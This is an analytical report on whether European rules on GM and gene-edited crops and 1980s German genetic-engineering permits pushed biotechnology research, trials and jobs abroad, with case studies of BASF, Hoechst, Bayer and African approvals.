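American and Argentine farmers began planting GM soy in 1996, two years before EU approvals stopped. By 2001 GM varieties covered about two thirds of the US soybean area and most of Argentina's. Brazilian farmers smuggled GM seed from Argentina while it was still illegal at home, and their government legalised it from 2003. The seed let farmers spray one herbicide over the whole field, which made weed control cheaper and easier regardless of what European farmers were allowed to plant.

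Europe's dependence on imported soy also predates GM crops, going back to the 1960s, when the European Economic Community agreed to admit oilseeds without tariffs. According to WWF, world imports of soybeans, meal and oil came to 238 million tonnes in 2019/20. The EU's roughly 30 million tonnes are about an eighth of that, and China buys far more. Most GM soy production in the Americas is therefore a continuation of earlier soy farming there rather than production displaced from Europe.

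Some displacement is still likely, because European farmers might have grown more soy with GM seed. Romania offers a rough test, because its farmers planted GM soy on more than 100,000 hectares in 2006 and had to stop when the country joined the EU in January 2007. The total soy area fell from about 190,000 hectares to about 50,000 in 2008. At 2 tonnes per hectare, the lost harvest was about 280,000 tonnes, or 1% of EU soy imports. This figure overstates the effect of the GM rules, because drought and changes in subsidies also discouraged growers. The area later recovered without GM seed once the EU paid farmers to grow protein crops.

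If GM seed had raised the EU's present soy harvest by half, a generous assumption, the gain would be 1.5 million tonnes, about 5% of imports. Livestock farmers would have replaced nearly all of this missing soy with imports, so the displacement rate D is probably close to 1. But the restriction reduces EU production so little that it hardly affects world output. Harm could still rise if the replacement soy comes from newly cleared land, since r would then be above 1.

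European buyers have also discouraged GM planting in other countries. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat after North American growers said they might lose customers in Europe and Japan. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat in 2020 but delayed commercial planting until Brazil, its main customer, accepted it. Most soy is fed to animals, whose meat needs no GM label in Europe, while most wheat goes into foods such as bread and pasta, which would need one if the wheat were GM. This difference probably helps explain why exporters planted GM soy freely but hesitated over wheat.

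### African governments and European buyers

Similar fears may have kept GM crops out of much of Africa. If so, Europe's restriction reduced GM planting abroad, and D could be negative. Critics of Europe most often cite Zambia, which refused American GM maize offered as food aid during a hunger crisis in 2002. Officials gave health risks as a reason, but they also worried that farmers would plant some of the grain and that European customers would then reject Zambian produce.

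The American political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that Europe spread its caution about GM crops to Africa through food trade, aid, campaign groups and help with drafting biosafety laws. Mauro Vigani, Valentina Raimondi and Alessandro Olper (2012) provide some statistical support for the role of trade. They scored the GM rules of about 60 countries and found that countries with dissimilar rules traded less with each other, which gives an exporting country a reason to match its customers' rules.

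Little of what Africa exported was at risk, however. Europe buys mostly coffee, cocoa, tea, fruit and flowers from the continent, and farmers grow almost no GM versions of these anywhere. Paarlberg himself found in a 2006 analysis that most African exports of crops that have GM versions went to other African countries. Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson (2005) simulated the trade-off with a model of the world economy. They concluded that EU import barriers would reduce Africa's gains from GM crops only slightly, and that African countries that banned GM imports to protect their sales to Europe would lose far more than they gained.

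Governments may still have acted on an exaggerated fear. But officials usually gave several reasons, and other explanations fit many cases. Many countries had no law under which a company could apply for approval. Seed companies designed their first products for large American farms and ignored African staples such as cowpea and cassava. Kenya banned GM imports in 2012 after a French study, retracted by the journal a year later, reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. Burkina Faso, a cotton exporter, planted GM cotton from 2008 and abandoned it by 2016 because the fibres were too short, not because buyers objected to genetic modification. European aid or campaign groups could also have led governments to copy Europe's restrictions without any fear of losing customers.

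South Africa has grown GM crops since the late 1990s and still sells plenty of fruit and wine to Europe. Sudan approved GM cotton in 2012, followed by Nigeria and Ethiopia in 2018 and Kenya in 2019. Nigeria approved an insect-resistant GM cowpea in 2019 and a GM maize in 2024, and Ghana approved the cowpea in 2022. Kenya lifted its ban on GM imports in 2022, but opponents went to court, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended them again while it considered the case.

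The choice of cotton and cowpeas is consistent with some lingering concern about European buyers. Cotton fibre isn't food, and West Africans eat most of the cowpeas they grow. The EU had also barred Nigerian dried beans since 2015 over pesticide residues, so Nigeria had few European cowpea sales to lose. But both crops suffer badly from insects, which is reason enough to start with them. On this evidence, European buyers probably delayed some African approvals, but nobody can say for how many years or how many hectares were affected, so the sign of D for GM crops as a whole remains uncertain.

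### The new law on gene-edited plants

Older genetic engineering usually inserts a gene from another species. Newer tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without leaving any foreign gene behind. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fall under the GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate law for them. According to the European Commission, it came into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the existing GM rules cover these plants until then.

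The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Once national or EU authorities verify this, farmers can plant them much like any other crop. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment, approval and labelling. Governments will be able to ban the planting of category 2 plants, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, and category 1 seed must carry a label. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

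Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter category 1, however small the genetic change. The new law doesn't cover plants with genes from species they could not cross with. Today's GM soybeans and MON810 therefore remain under the old rules, and the law will do little to change what European livestock eat. It is more likely to first affect crops such as low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes, which developers outside the EU already sell or have in late development.

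The EU also had a practical reason to change the rules. If a gene-edited plant has the same DNA as a natural mutant, no laboratory test can tell them apart, so import controls would depend on exporters' honesty. European farmers could have been banned from growing crops that were being imported undetected.

*O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (Último Segundo, 2026) reports that Friends of the Earth accuses the EU of putting biotechnology companies' profits ahead of farmers, while Detlef Weigel of the Max Planck Institute for Biology supports the distinction between the categories. In late 2026 the Commission was still preparing the detailed procedures for verifying plants, and it must adopt them before July 2028. Some African governments acted before Europe this time. Nigeria issued guidelines in 2020 that exempt gene-edited plants without foreign DNA from its GM rules, and Kenya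 did the same in 2022.

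## Plant biotechnology firms and research leaving Europe

In 1983 scientists in Ghent and Cologne were among the first to put a working foreign gene into a plant. By the late 1990s German, Swiss, British and French companies were developing GM crops for sale. Several later moved that work to the United States or gave it up, and some blamed European politics. But most farmers who bought GM seed were in the Americas, so companies had a reason to go there whatever Europe decided.

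### BASF's plans of January 2012

The German chemical company BASF set up a plant biotechnology subsidiary, BASF Plant Science, in 1998. On 16 January 2012 it announced that the subsidiary's headquarters would move from Limburgerhof, in south-western Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. BASF also said it would close sites at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden, and stop developing crops meant to be grown only in Europe: several potatoes, bred for industrial starch or to resist late blight, and a wheat that resisted fungal disease. Stefan Marcinowski, a board member, said that further investment in such crops made no business sense because most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology.

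Press reports differed on what would happen to the jobs. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported that BASF would move its biotechnology research to the US, with the loss of 140 jobs in Europe. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that many of those 140 jobs would move to the US, Berlin or Belgium. Neither account quite matches BASF's own statement, reproduced in PotatoPro's *BASF stops development of GM Potatoes* (2012). The company planned to transfer 123 posts to other Plant Science sites and cut 78, leaving 140 fewer in Europe. If all the cuts were in Europe, the other 62 posts lost there were transferred to sites outside Europe.

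| BASF's plan | Posts |
|---|---|
| Net reduction in Europe | 140 |
| Posts cut | 78 |
| Posts transferred out of Europe (140 − 78) | 62 |
| Posts transferred within Europe (123 − 62) | 61 |

The 140 therefore includes posts that went to America but not those that went to Berlin or Ghent. If European restrictions caused the whole change, the displacement rate D for BASF's plant biotechnology jobs was 62 ÷ 140, or about 0.44. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the posts might have moved anyway.

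BASF also promised to strengthen its laboratories in Berlin and Ghent, which searched for useful plant genes. ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) reported that Peter Eckes, the subsidiary's president, said the company was not leaving Europe completely. These laboratories could be useful to BASF even if European farmers never planted the resulting crops, because a gene discovered in Belgium can go into American maize.

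BASF also kept some plant biotechnology work at Limburgerhof. It planned to keep 11 posts there, in functions such as regulatory affairs. A year later, BASF (2013) still described Limburgerhof as the home of its research on disease-resistant soybeans, and in 2016 the site was on its list of plant biotechnology locations.

### How long the move lasted

A month after the announcement, BASF (2012) said it would spend $33 million on laboratories and greenhouses near Raleigh for plant biotechnology and insect control. In January 2013 it dropped its remaining potato applications in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty and the threat that protesters would destroy its fields. It also ended an American project to make maize more nutritious, cutting about 40 jobs and closing six field sites in the Midwest.

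BASF (2016) then planned much larger cuts, eliminating about 350 of its 700 plant biotechnology posts, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. It was dropping projects that were technically very difficult and would have needed much more time and money. The European cuts mean that at least a quarter of the posts were still in Europe four years after the headquarters left. The North American cuts were more than twice the 62 posts BASF had planned to move there in 2012, so most of North Carolina's gain may have been short-lived.

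In 2018 BASF bought a large part of Bayer's seed and herbicide business for €7.6 billion and took on about 4,500 employees worldwide, according to BASF (2018). Bayer sold it because competition authorities would not otherwise let it buy Monsanto. *BASF kommt bei Vorbereitung für Börsengang voran* (onvista, 2026) gives the price as €5.9 billion, which probably covers only the first of two agreements.

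BASF's purchase included a research centre in Ghent that had grown out of Plant Genetic Systems, a company local scientists founded in 1982. The centre had already changed owners several times but stayed in the city. The takeover increased BASF's research staff in Europe but not the total number of researchers there. BASF (2019) described Ghent as an integral part of its work on hybrid wheat, which breeders produce by crossing two chosen parent lines.

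BASF closed its biotechnology site in Gatersleben after 2012 but has since been hiring there. Its advertisement *Hybrid Wheat Breeder (m/f/d)* (2025) sought someone to develop wheat for Germany and Poland. The job is probably in the business BASF bought from Bayer. It isn't a return of the GM work, since crossing wheat plants doesn't bring them under the GM rules.

BASF's whole farm division now has its headquarters in Limburgerhof. The division employs more than 14,000 people worldwide, and BASF wants it to be ready for a stock market listing by mid-2027, according to Reuters' *BASF-Agrarchef treibt Börsengang von Sparte voran* (2026). It is also building a laboratory there to test the environmental effects of pesticides (BASF Agricultural Solutions, 2026). The division plans to launch its next GM crop, a soybean that resists nematodes (tiny worms that attack the roots), in the United States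 and Brazil from 2028. The EU has approved the soybean for import.

### Syngenta, Monsanto and company mergers

Syngenta, a Swiss company, announced in 2004 that it would move its GM crop research from Jealott's Hill in southern England to North Carolina. It kept Jealott's Hill as a centre for pesticide research. Syngenta had been formed in 2000 from the agricultural businesses of Novartis and AstraZeneca, and the merger left it with biotechnology laboratories on both sides of the Atlantic. Ciba-Geigy, a forerunner of Novartis, had opened the American one in 1984. Europe's hostility to GM crops may have helped decide which laboratory lost the work, but the merger had already given Syngenta a reason to combine them.

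Monsanto, an American company, had less to move. In 2003 it decided to sell its European wheat-breeding business in Cambridge. RAGT, a French seed company, bought the business and continued breeding there. In 2013 Monsanto announced that it would withdraw nearly all its pending applications to plant new GM crops in the EU. It was giving up on a market and had no European laboratory to relocate as a result.

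Even without a moratorium, the Americas would have been the larger market for GM maize and soybeans. EU farmers grow about 10 million hectares of maize and few soybeans, while US farmers plant more than 30 million hectares of each. BASF Plant Science had worked near Raleigh since 1998, and it cited being close to its main markets as a reason for moving its headquarters there. BASF had also opened a drug laboratory in Massachusetts in 1988, so it had experience doing research in the US.

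But the customers were in the Americas partly because European farmers could not plant most GM crops, so a company that followed its customers was also responding to the restriction. BASF's starch potatoes are better evidence that European conditions mattered. The EU grows several times as many potatoes as the US, where most industrial starch comes from maize. When BASF stopped developing starch potatoes for Europe, it didn't restart the work in North Carolina. The restriction and public hostility seem to have ended these projects rather than moved them abroad.

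The effect of the law is hard to separate from that of public hostility to GM crops. BASF waited 13 years for permission to grow its Amflora starch potato, according to DW, and got it in 2010. For 2011 the company planned only 2 hectares in Germany and 15 in Sweden, according to CHEManager's *German Farm Group Regrets BASF's GMO Move To U.S* (2012). Protesters had repeatedly destroyed GM fields in Germany, and test sites needed constant guards. A faster approval would have saved BASF money, but the company might still have struggled to find farmers and starch buyers.

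### Where the field trials went

Before selling a GM crop, a company has to test it outdoors for several seasons. Each trial in the EU requires notifying the national authority, so the notifications are a fairly direct measure of product development. The existing long-run series combine several sources, as does the table, which uses counts from Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, the campaign group Testbiotech (2024), the French monitoring group Inf’OGM and a student thesis by Allmark (2025), *When Law Governs Science*.

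| Period | EU field-trial notifications | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001 | 1,687 in total | Lheureux and Menrad |
| Busiest years of the late 1990s | over 250 a year | Testbiotech |
| 2006 | 139 | Allmark |
| 2014 to early 2020 | about 10 a year | Inf’OGM |
| 2022 | 6 | Allmark |

Lheureux and Menrad found that notifications of GM crop trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, and attributed the fall mainly to the halt in EU approvals. Trials remained legal, but there was little point in testing a crop that nobody could get approved. In a survey cited by Allmark, companies and research institutes also mentioned low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Many of the remaining trials were in Spain, the only EU country with a sizeable GM harvest. Spain accounted for 30 of the 41 applications made by May 2012, according to GMWatch's *Fewer GM crop trials in Europe* (2012).

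Field trials in the United States did not collapse when European ones did. Jorge Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues at the US Department of Agriculture reported in 2014 that approved field releases reached 1,194 in 2002 and then averaged about 800 a year. Allmark, citing a 2008 government report, gives about 1,500 a year, but that figure may include permits to transport GM plants. The comparison supports the view that something specific to Europe caused the fall, though it can't separate the effect of the approval rules from that of consumers' hostility.

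There is much less evidence that the trials moved to America. Europe lost about 190 trials a year, a 76% fall from about 250. A lasting American gain of that size should be visible, but the American average after 2002 was lower than the peak. Normal variation from year to year could hide a smaller shift. However, companies had little reason to repeat cancelled European trials in America, because they could learn little from a trial in Iowa about how a potato would cope with German weather and disease.

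Blight-resistant potatoes show how research can stay in a country while the product is sold elsewhere. Scientists at the Sainsbury Laboratory in Norwich isolated a resistance gene from a wild South American potato. Simplot, an American company, licensed the gene and put it into potatoes that it sells in the US, where growers were the first to use it. Simplot already had its own GM potato programme, so its sales were largely a continuation of work under way abroad.

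### Patents and the traits nobody developed

WIPO, the UN's patent agency, found that the EU fell increasingly behind the US in plant biotechnology patent filings from 1995. The EU didn't stop approving GM crops until October 1998, so the halt can't explain the first three years of the widening gap. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, which gave US companies a reason to invest more. The halt may have widened the gap later, but WIPO says that showing this conclusively would need further research.

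*Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* reports that Europe's share of the world's agricultural research spending fell from a third in the mid-1990s to under 10% by 2013, and attributes the loss of billions of euros to European regulation. The figures for Europe's share come from the consultancy Phillips McDougall and probably refer to research on pesticides for the European market. If so, they show little about where companies did their GM research.

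Europe's halt may also have reduced research in other countries. Gregory Graff, Alan Bennett and David Zilberman studied 558 attempts to improve the quality of crops, for example by making them more nutritious or slower to ripen. The number of such innovations levelled off around 1998 and then fell, according to UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*. Zilberman thought the most likely cause was the European halt and its influence on regulators elsewhere. If he is right, D for this kind of research was negative. The halt would then have reduced US research too, so the difference between Europe and the US would understate Europe's loss.

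However, the argument rests mostly on timing, and companies had other reasons to lose interest. The Flavr Savr, a slow-ripening tomato and the first GM food on sale in the US, had lost money and disappeared from shops before 1998. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, also paid for part of the study.

### Gene editing after the 2018 ruling

In July 2018, the EU court ruled that the GM rules apply to gene-edited plants. National authorities that had decided otherwise had to withdraw their decisions, according to *Genome Edited Crops Touch the Market*. Stratfor's *EU a ruling on gene editing adds another wrinkle to trade talks* (2018) predicted that more biotechnology companies would leave Europe. *The evolving landscape around genome editing in agriculture* later reported that large companies had moved their advanced breeding programmes out of Europe, but did not name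 any.

The same article gives China 60% of the world's agricultural patents on CRISPR gene editing, against 26% for the US and 8% for Europe. These shares are poor evidence of the ruling's effect, because patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, so a count available by 2020 must consist almost entirely of inventions from before July 2018. European patent law also did not change, and companies can still patent edited crops in Europe, though the patents may be worth less there, as Managing IP's *CJEU GMO ruling could lessen CRISPR agri-patent worth but won’t stop filing* noted.

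Dominik Modrzejewski and colleagues reviewed studies of gene editing in plants published up to May 2018, before the ruling, and found more from China than from any other country. The Chinese government had spent heavily on this research for years. It did not issue rules for approving edited crops until 2022, so Chinese scientists took the lead before farmers in China could plant the results. China's rise is mostly a continuation of work already under way there, and the gap with Europe would have opened without the ruling.

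There is some direct evidence that the ruling affected companies' decisions. The German seed company KWS had wanted a shared pool of CRISPR patents that plant breeders could license. According to Managing IP's *European GMO ruling stems CRISPR patent pool efforts*, KWS's head of legal affairs, Claudia Hallebach, said the pool became less urgent after the ruling because nobody knew whether edited varieties could be sold in Europe. This was a delay in preparing products for market, and it doesn't show that KWS moved any research.

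Laboratory research remained legal, and Europe still has a lot of it. The European Plant Science Organisation, which criticised the ruling, represents 200 research institutions with more than 26,000 people, according to *European Court of Justice delivers no justice to Europe on genome‐edited crops*. The ruling was a greater threat to field testing. On 5 June 2018, Rothamsted Research in England began a field trial of CRISPR-edited camelina, an oilseed plant. Seven weeks later, the ruling classified the plants as GM crops. Faure and Napier (2018), in *Europe’s first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?*, expected the GM rules to make it harder to turn publicly funded research into usable crops.

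EU countries have authorised about 60 trials of gene-edited plants since 2016, according to Testbiotech's *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering*. That is only a handful a year for the whole bloc, though trials might have been rare at first under any rules because the technology was new.

Britain is a better test because it left the EU and then relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants in England. Testbiotech found that trials increased afterwards. VLOG's earlier *More field trials with plants from New Genetic Engineering in Europe* counted 18 in the UK since Brexit and 35 in the EU since 2016, although the EU has more than six times as many people. British and EU scientists work on similar crops, so the difference suggests that the EU's rules held back testing. But the numbers are small, and a few active institutes such as Rothamsted could account for much of the British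 total.

From July 2028, developers can use the lighter rules in the EU's new law on gene-edited plants. If field trials then increase in the EU but not in countries whose rules stay the same, the case that the 2018 ruling suppressed European field testing will be much stronger.

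## German drug companies and genetic engineering in the 1980s

In the late 1980s West Germany's three big chemical companies, BASF, Hoechst and Bayer, all chose foreign sites for work on genetically engineered drugs. BASF chose Massachusetts, long before it moved its crop research to North Carolina. The usual explanation is German law. The foreword to *Reversal of Fortune* (1999), a collection edited by Silvia, says that a strict 1990 law stunted the industry, that chemical companies moved research abroad and that thousands of entrepreneurs left.

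But the three companies made these decisions before the law existed. For most of the 1980s, West Germany had no ban on genetic engineering in factories and hardly any legislation that mentioned it. Permits, protests and lawsuits delayed companies instead. A court imposed something close to a ban in November 1989, but only in one state, and parliament ended it the following year.

### Permits without a law

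Government guidelines had set safety rules for laboratories since 1978. They were binding only for publicly funded research, though companies promised to follow them, according to *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt, 2023). A factory also needed a permit under the federal emissions law, which was not written for engineered bacteria. In January 1987 a parliamentary commission called for binding legislation. Two years later, the only substantial result was a change to the emissions rules requiring public consultation on new production plants, according to a document from the federal parliament (Bundestag).

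Local officials therefore had a lot of discretion, and the outcome depended on where a company applied. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, found that Boehringer Mannheim got approval within a few months to expand its plant at Penzberg, in conservative Bavaria. BASF in Ludwigshafen and the smaller Grünenthal in Cologne waited a year or two. Hoechst waited more than four years in Frankfurt.

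### Hoechst's insulin plant

Hoechst had made insulin in Frankfurt since 1923, originally from the pancreases of slaughtered animals. In the late 1970s it began planning to make human insulin with bacteria that carry the human gene. The new plant would grow the bacteria, extract a raw form of the hormone from them and convert it into insulin. Hoechst had hoped to be in full production by the mid-1980s, according to Williams in *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany*.

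Arthur Daemmrich describes the dispute over Hoechst's plant in a chapter of Silvia's collection. In 1984 the national safety commission placed the project in the second of four risk levels. The state of Hesse approved construction in June 1985 without a public hearing, because officials put the process in the same class as making wine or cheese. Residents of the Höchst district, who already blamed the company for polluting their air, formed a group to oppose the plant. Later that year the Greens joined Hesse's government, and Joschka Fischer became environment minister. His ministry revoked and blocked Hoechst's permits. After an election in April 1987, a Christian Democrat replaced him, cancelled the planned hearings and approved the plant.

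The residents kept objecting. Williams reported that officials approved the second stage of the project, then suspended the permit after several hundred people protested. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called the delay "terrifying" and "ridiculous". Bain reported in *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence* that the nearly finished plant, which had cost $38 million, had stood idle since 1987.

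In November 1989 Hesse's highest administrative court ordered Hoechst to stop building a genetic engineering plant. The judges ruled that companies could not build or run plants using genetic engineering until parliament specifically allowed the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. For genetic engineering, the ruling reversed the usual principle that a business may do whatever the law does not forbid.

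Parliament passed a genetic engineering law in March 1990. It made state authorities responsible for approvals, set deadlines for their decisions and gave the public a say in many permits for commercial facilities. Activists had wanted to stop much of what the law permitted, and many thought they had failed. In November, Bayer and Hoechst told the research minister that they welcomed the legal certainty and could manage the paperwork, according to von Schwerin and colleagues. The loudest complaints came from scientists at public institutes, and parliament loosened the law in 1993.

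Hoechst still took years to start production. In June 1994, more than two years after the application, the authorities approved a $66.8 million version of the insulin plant, according to The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994). Regular production began only in the late 1990s. The courts can't have caused all of this last delay, because Weber and colleagues found that Hoechst put no significant money into expanding the plant until at least the mid-1990s.

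Throughout the dispute, the American company Eli Lilly sold genetically engineered insulin in Germany. Patients used it without much controversy because the protesters' main target was Hoechst's factory. Lilly had developed its insulin before Hoechst's troubles began and would have sold it in Germany anyway, so most of its business there was continuation. Some of its German sales were probably displacement, because Hoechst had no equivalent product. But Hoechst kept selling other insulin, so Lilly can't have gained every patient the new factory would have supplied.

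### Moves to America, France and Belgium

The main moves came within a year or two of each other:

- **Hoechst.** In 1988 the board decided to make future biotechnology investments outside Germany. It began with sites in France and Belgium belonging to its subsidiary Roussel-Uclaf.
- **Bayer.** The company set up production in Berkeley, California, in 1988. It also announced laboratories there and in West Haven, Connecticut.
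- **BASF.** In 1988 it decided to build a $100 million research centre in Worcester, Massachusetts.

Henkel, another German chemical company, chose Santa Rosa in California, according to Bain.

Hoechst's decision is the clearest case of displacement. Weber and colleagues report that the board wanted to avoid costly approval delays and bad publicity. Hoechst still kept a good deal of biotechnology research in Germany, at its Marburg subsidiary, Behringwerke.

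Bayer's motives are harder to separate. Its planned Wuppertal plant for a blood-clotting protein was running late, which gave it a reason to produce elsewhere. But it had owned a drug company in Berkeley since the 1970s and might have expanded there anyway. The United States also led in research. In 1981, well before the permit disputes, Hoechst agreed to pay Massachusetts General Hospital $70 million over ten years to set up a molecular biology department and train Hoechst's scientists.

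Von Schwerin and colleagues report that in a survey for the research ministry, molecular biologists at one large company suspected management of using public hostility as an excuse to postpone or abandon work that would not pay soon. This was only an impression, but Weber and his co-authors' interviews make it plausible.

Daemmrich looked for capital flight in American investment statistics and found none. German companies invested about $2 billion a year in the United States throughout the 1980s, much of it in chemicals and drugs. The amount rose sharply only after 1992, when Germany was relaxing its rules. This is good evidence against a general exodus, but a shift in biotechnology could easily be too small to show up in these totals, since BASF's whole research centre cost only 5% of one year's investment. Daemmrich's employment figures are less useful, because the table lists more than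 five million American employees under German owners, which is almost certainly the total for all foreign owners.

### How protest reached the boardroom

Weber and colleagues studied Hoechst, Bayer, BASF, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, which made up about 80% of the research-intensive part of the German drug industry. They collected 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage and company documents. They also interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists, most of them for more than two hours.

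Protesters had little direct power over these companies. The main shareholders rejected their proposals, and labour leaders saw them as a threat to jobs. Doctors went on prescribing genetically engineered drugs from abroad. Executives thought the protesters were wrong and fought them in public. Yet the protests influenced boards' spending in three ways.

Managers who promoted biotechnology lost influence because colleagues associated them with bad publicity. Many scientists who might have supported them kept quiet. A former head of research recalled that some did not tell their children what they worked on, in case teachers criticised them.

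The protests also gave opponents of genetic engineering inside the company a respectable argument, since they could now cite safety or public opinion as well as their own interests. Traditional drug researchers were mostly organic chemists, and some feared that molecular biology would make their skills obsolete. Managers of chemical divisions wanted the investment for their own divisions.

Finally, the threat of delay made German projects look less profitable. One executive gave a rule of thumb for how setbacks reduce a drug's total return:

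| Setback | Loss of total return |
|---|---|
| Development costs 50% over budget | 10% |
| Production costs 50% over budget | 15% |
| Launch one year late | 30% |

By this rule, a company would do better to go 50% over budget on both development and production than to lose a year waiting for a permit. A board could therefore reject a German site for financial reasons, even if it had no sympathy for the protesters.

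These accounts come from people looking back years later, and an executive whose project failed may prefer to blame activists. The documents make the study more convincing than interviews alone would, especially for Hoechst, but they are weaker evidence of what each board would have done in a country with less opposition to genetic engineering.

### Why the two Boehringers did better

Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, which were separate companies, both kept their main biotechnology operations where they were and launched a series of products. Hoechst and Bayer had started just as early but had achieved much less by 2000.

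Location helped the Boehringers. Their biotechnology plants were in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, where conservatives held power securely and there were few activists. Frankfurt and Cologne, near Hoechst and Bayer, had large networks of experienced protesters. Boehringer Mannheim was also little known, and because it was privately owned, it had no public shareholder meetings for activists to disrupt.

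The boards also differed. Weber and colleagues added Merck of Darmstadt to the original six companies and classified their board members from 1985 to 1989 by training and experience.

| Company | Chemists | Medicine, pharmacy or biochemistry | Biotechnology products by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASF | 62% | 8% | Less successful |
| Merck | 47% | 18% | Less successful |
| Hoechst | 40% | 17% | Less successful |
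| Bayer | 39% | 9% | Less successful |
| Schering | 14% | 32% | More successful |
| Boehringer Mannheim | 0% | 49% | More successful |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 0% | 65% | More successful |

Executives at the Boehringers regarded biotechnology as the future of their only real business, so they compared biotechnology projects with one another. At Hoechst, biotechnology projects often competed with chemical products. A former executive recalled colleagues asking why they should wait ten years for uncertain profits from biotechnology when a chemical could make money in two or three.

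The table also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve the protests. All four less successful companies had large chemical businesses, while the three successful ones specialised in drugs or were becoming specialists. Exposure to protest explains the results less well, because Schering was in Berlin, one of the centres of the movement. Seven companies are too few to show how much the protests added to the effect of chemical firms' habits.

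Schering's history also shows that a company could go abroad without failing. It largely avoided commercial biotechnology in the late 1980s. After a change of management in 1989, it began selling its chemical businesses, and in 1990 it bought two American biotechnology companies. In 1995, it hired Boehringer Ingelheim to make a multiple sclerosis drug in Baden-Württemberg rather than build a plant in Berlin.

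In an appendix to the study, Weber and his co-authors compared the German companies' product launches with those of 14 large American ones, allowing for drug sales, patents and alliances. Hoechst and Bayer did not differ significantly from the Americans. Schering and the two Boehringers did significantly better. BASF and Merck had no launches by 2000. The researchers call this analysis tentative, but it suggests that Germany's big disadvantage was in new companies rather than established ones.

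### What relocation cost

Moving abroad solved the permit problem but created others. Bayer divided research, development, production and marketing among several American units, each responsible for its own profits. These units had little experience working together, and some could not take a drug all the way to market. The people who controlled the money were in Germany, far from the laboratories.

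The distance between research and production matters in biotechnology because small changes in how a company grows cells can alter the drug, and much of the necessary know-how isn't written down. When Boehringer Ingelheim concentrated its drug research at headquarters in the early 1990s, it kept its biotechnology researchers beside the production plants in Biberach and Vienna. Boehringer is a model of a company that stayed in Germany, yet half of its main biotechnology sites were in Austria.

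Weber and colleagues tested the loss of contact with patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. They counted how often each unit of a company cited patents from the company's other units, for three German and six American companies from 1980 to 2000. Their estimates imply the following rates for the German headquarters units, relative to a comparable American unit:

| German unit | Before 1990 | From 1990 |
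|---|---|---|
| Bayer | 17% | 18% |
| Hoechst | 86% | 38% |

Hoechst's figures fit the argument well. Its German researchers drew much less on the rest of the company after the board sent new investment abroad. Bayer's researchers were just as isolated before the move to Berkeley as afterwards, so relocation can't be the main cause of their isolation. Bayer may have been bad at connecting its units. If so, putting more biotechnology in America made that existing weakness more damaging.

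BASF is a counterexample, but its drug came too late for the study, which stopped counting products in 2000. BASF's laboratory abroad, in Worcester, developed the arthritis drug Humira with a British company, Cambridge Antibody Technology. BASF was a chemical company with little commitment to drugs, and it sold its drug business to the American company Abbott in 2001, a year before Humira was approved. It therefore gave up most of the reward when Humira later became the best-selling medicine in the world.

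### Other reasons Germany fell behind

American biotechnology grew largely through new companies founded by university scientists. West Germany had almost none in the 1980s, mainly because hardly anyone would finance them. Even in the mid-1990s, Munich had only two venture capital firms, each making about one biotechnology investment a year, according to Horst Domdey, a biochemist and entrepreneur who contributed to Silvia's collection. Professors were civil servants with generous pensions, so starting a company was financially risky. Domdey says he was the first to resign from the University of Munich for the private sector.

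He had gone to the United States to learn molecular biology because he saw no opportunity in Germany. Companies that stayed in Germany also relied on American science. Boehringer Ingelheim worked with Genentech in California, and Boehringer Mannheim with Genetics Institute in Massachusetts. Such contracts are therefore poor evidence that a company was trying to avoid German rules.

Germany's share of the world's biotechnology patents fell from 20% in 1980 to 12% in 1995, while the American share rose from 30% to nearly 50%. The protests may have contributed, but a boom in American start-ups would have reduced Germany's share even if German companies had built every plant on time.

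### The recovery after 1995

In 1995 the German government responded to the shortage of new companies by launching BioRegio, a competition in which regions submitted plans for turning local research into businesses. Munich, the Heidelberg area and the Rhineland won. Public banks also offered loans on top of private investment, so a company that raised one million marks from a venture capital firm could have three million in total.

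By 1998 Germany had 173 companies doing biotechnology research and development, compared with about 1,270 in the United States, according to Domdey. Most of the German companies were very small and new. Munich had seven venture capital firms investing in the field, and some made ten deals a year.

The looser law of 1993 probably helped too. Daemmrich writes that researchers previously had to complete nearly a hundred forms for even the safest experiments. But investors were enthusiastic about technology companies everywhere in the late 1990s, and Berlin's biotechnology industry grew even though the city had not won the competition. The boom ended when technology shares crashed after 2000, and many of the young companies failed or shrank.

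Most of this was new activity, not work returning from abroad. Some scientists came back from American universities to join start-ups, but the big companies mostly kept their foreign laboratories where they were. A Bayer executive said it was "illusory" to hope that easier rules would bring the company's biotechnology research back to Germany. Hoechst merged with the French company Rhône-Poulenc in 1999 to form Aventis, with headquarters in Strasbourg.

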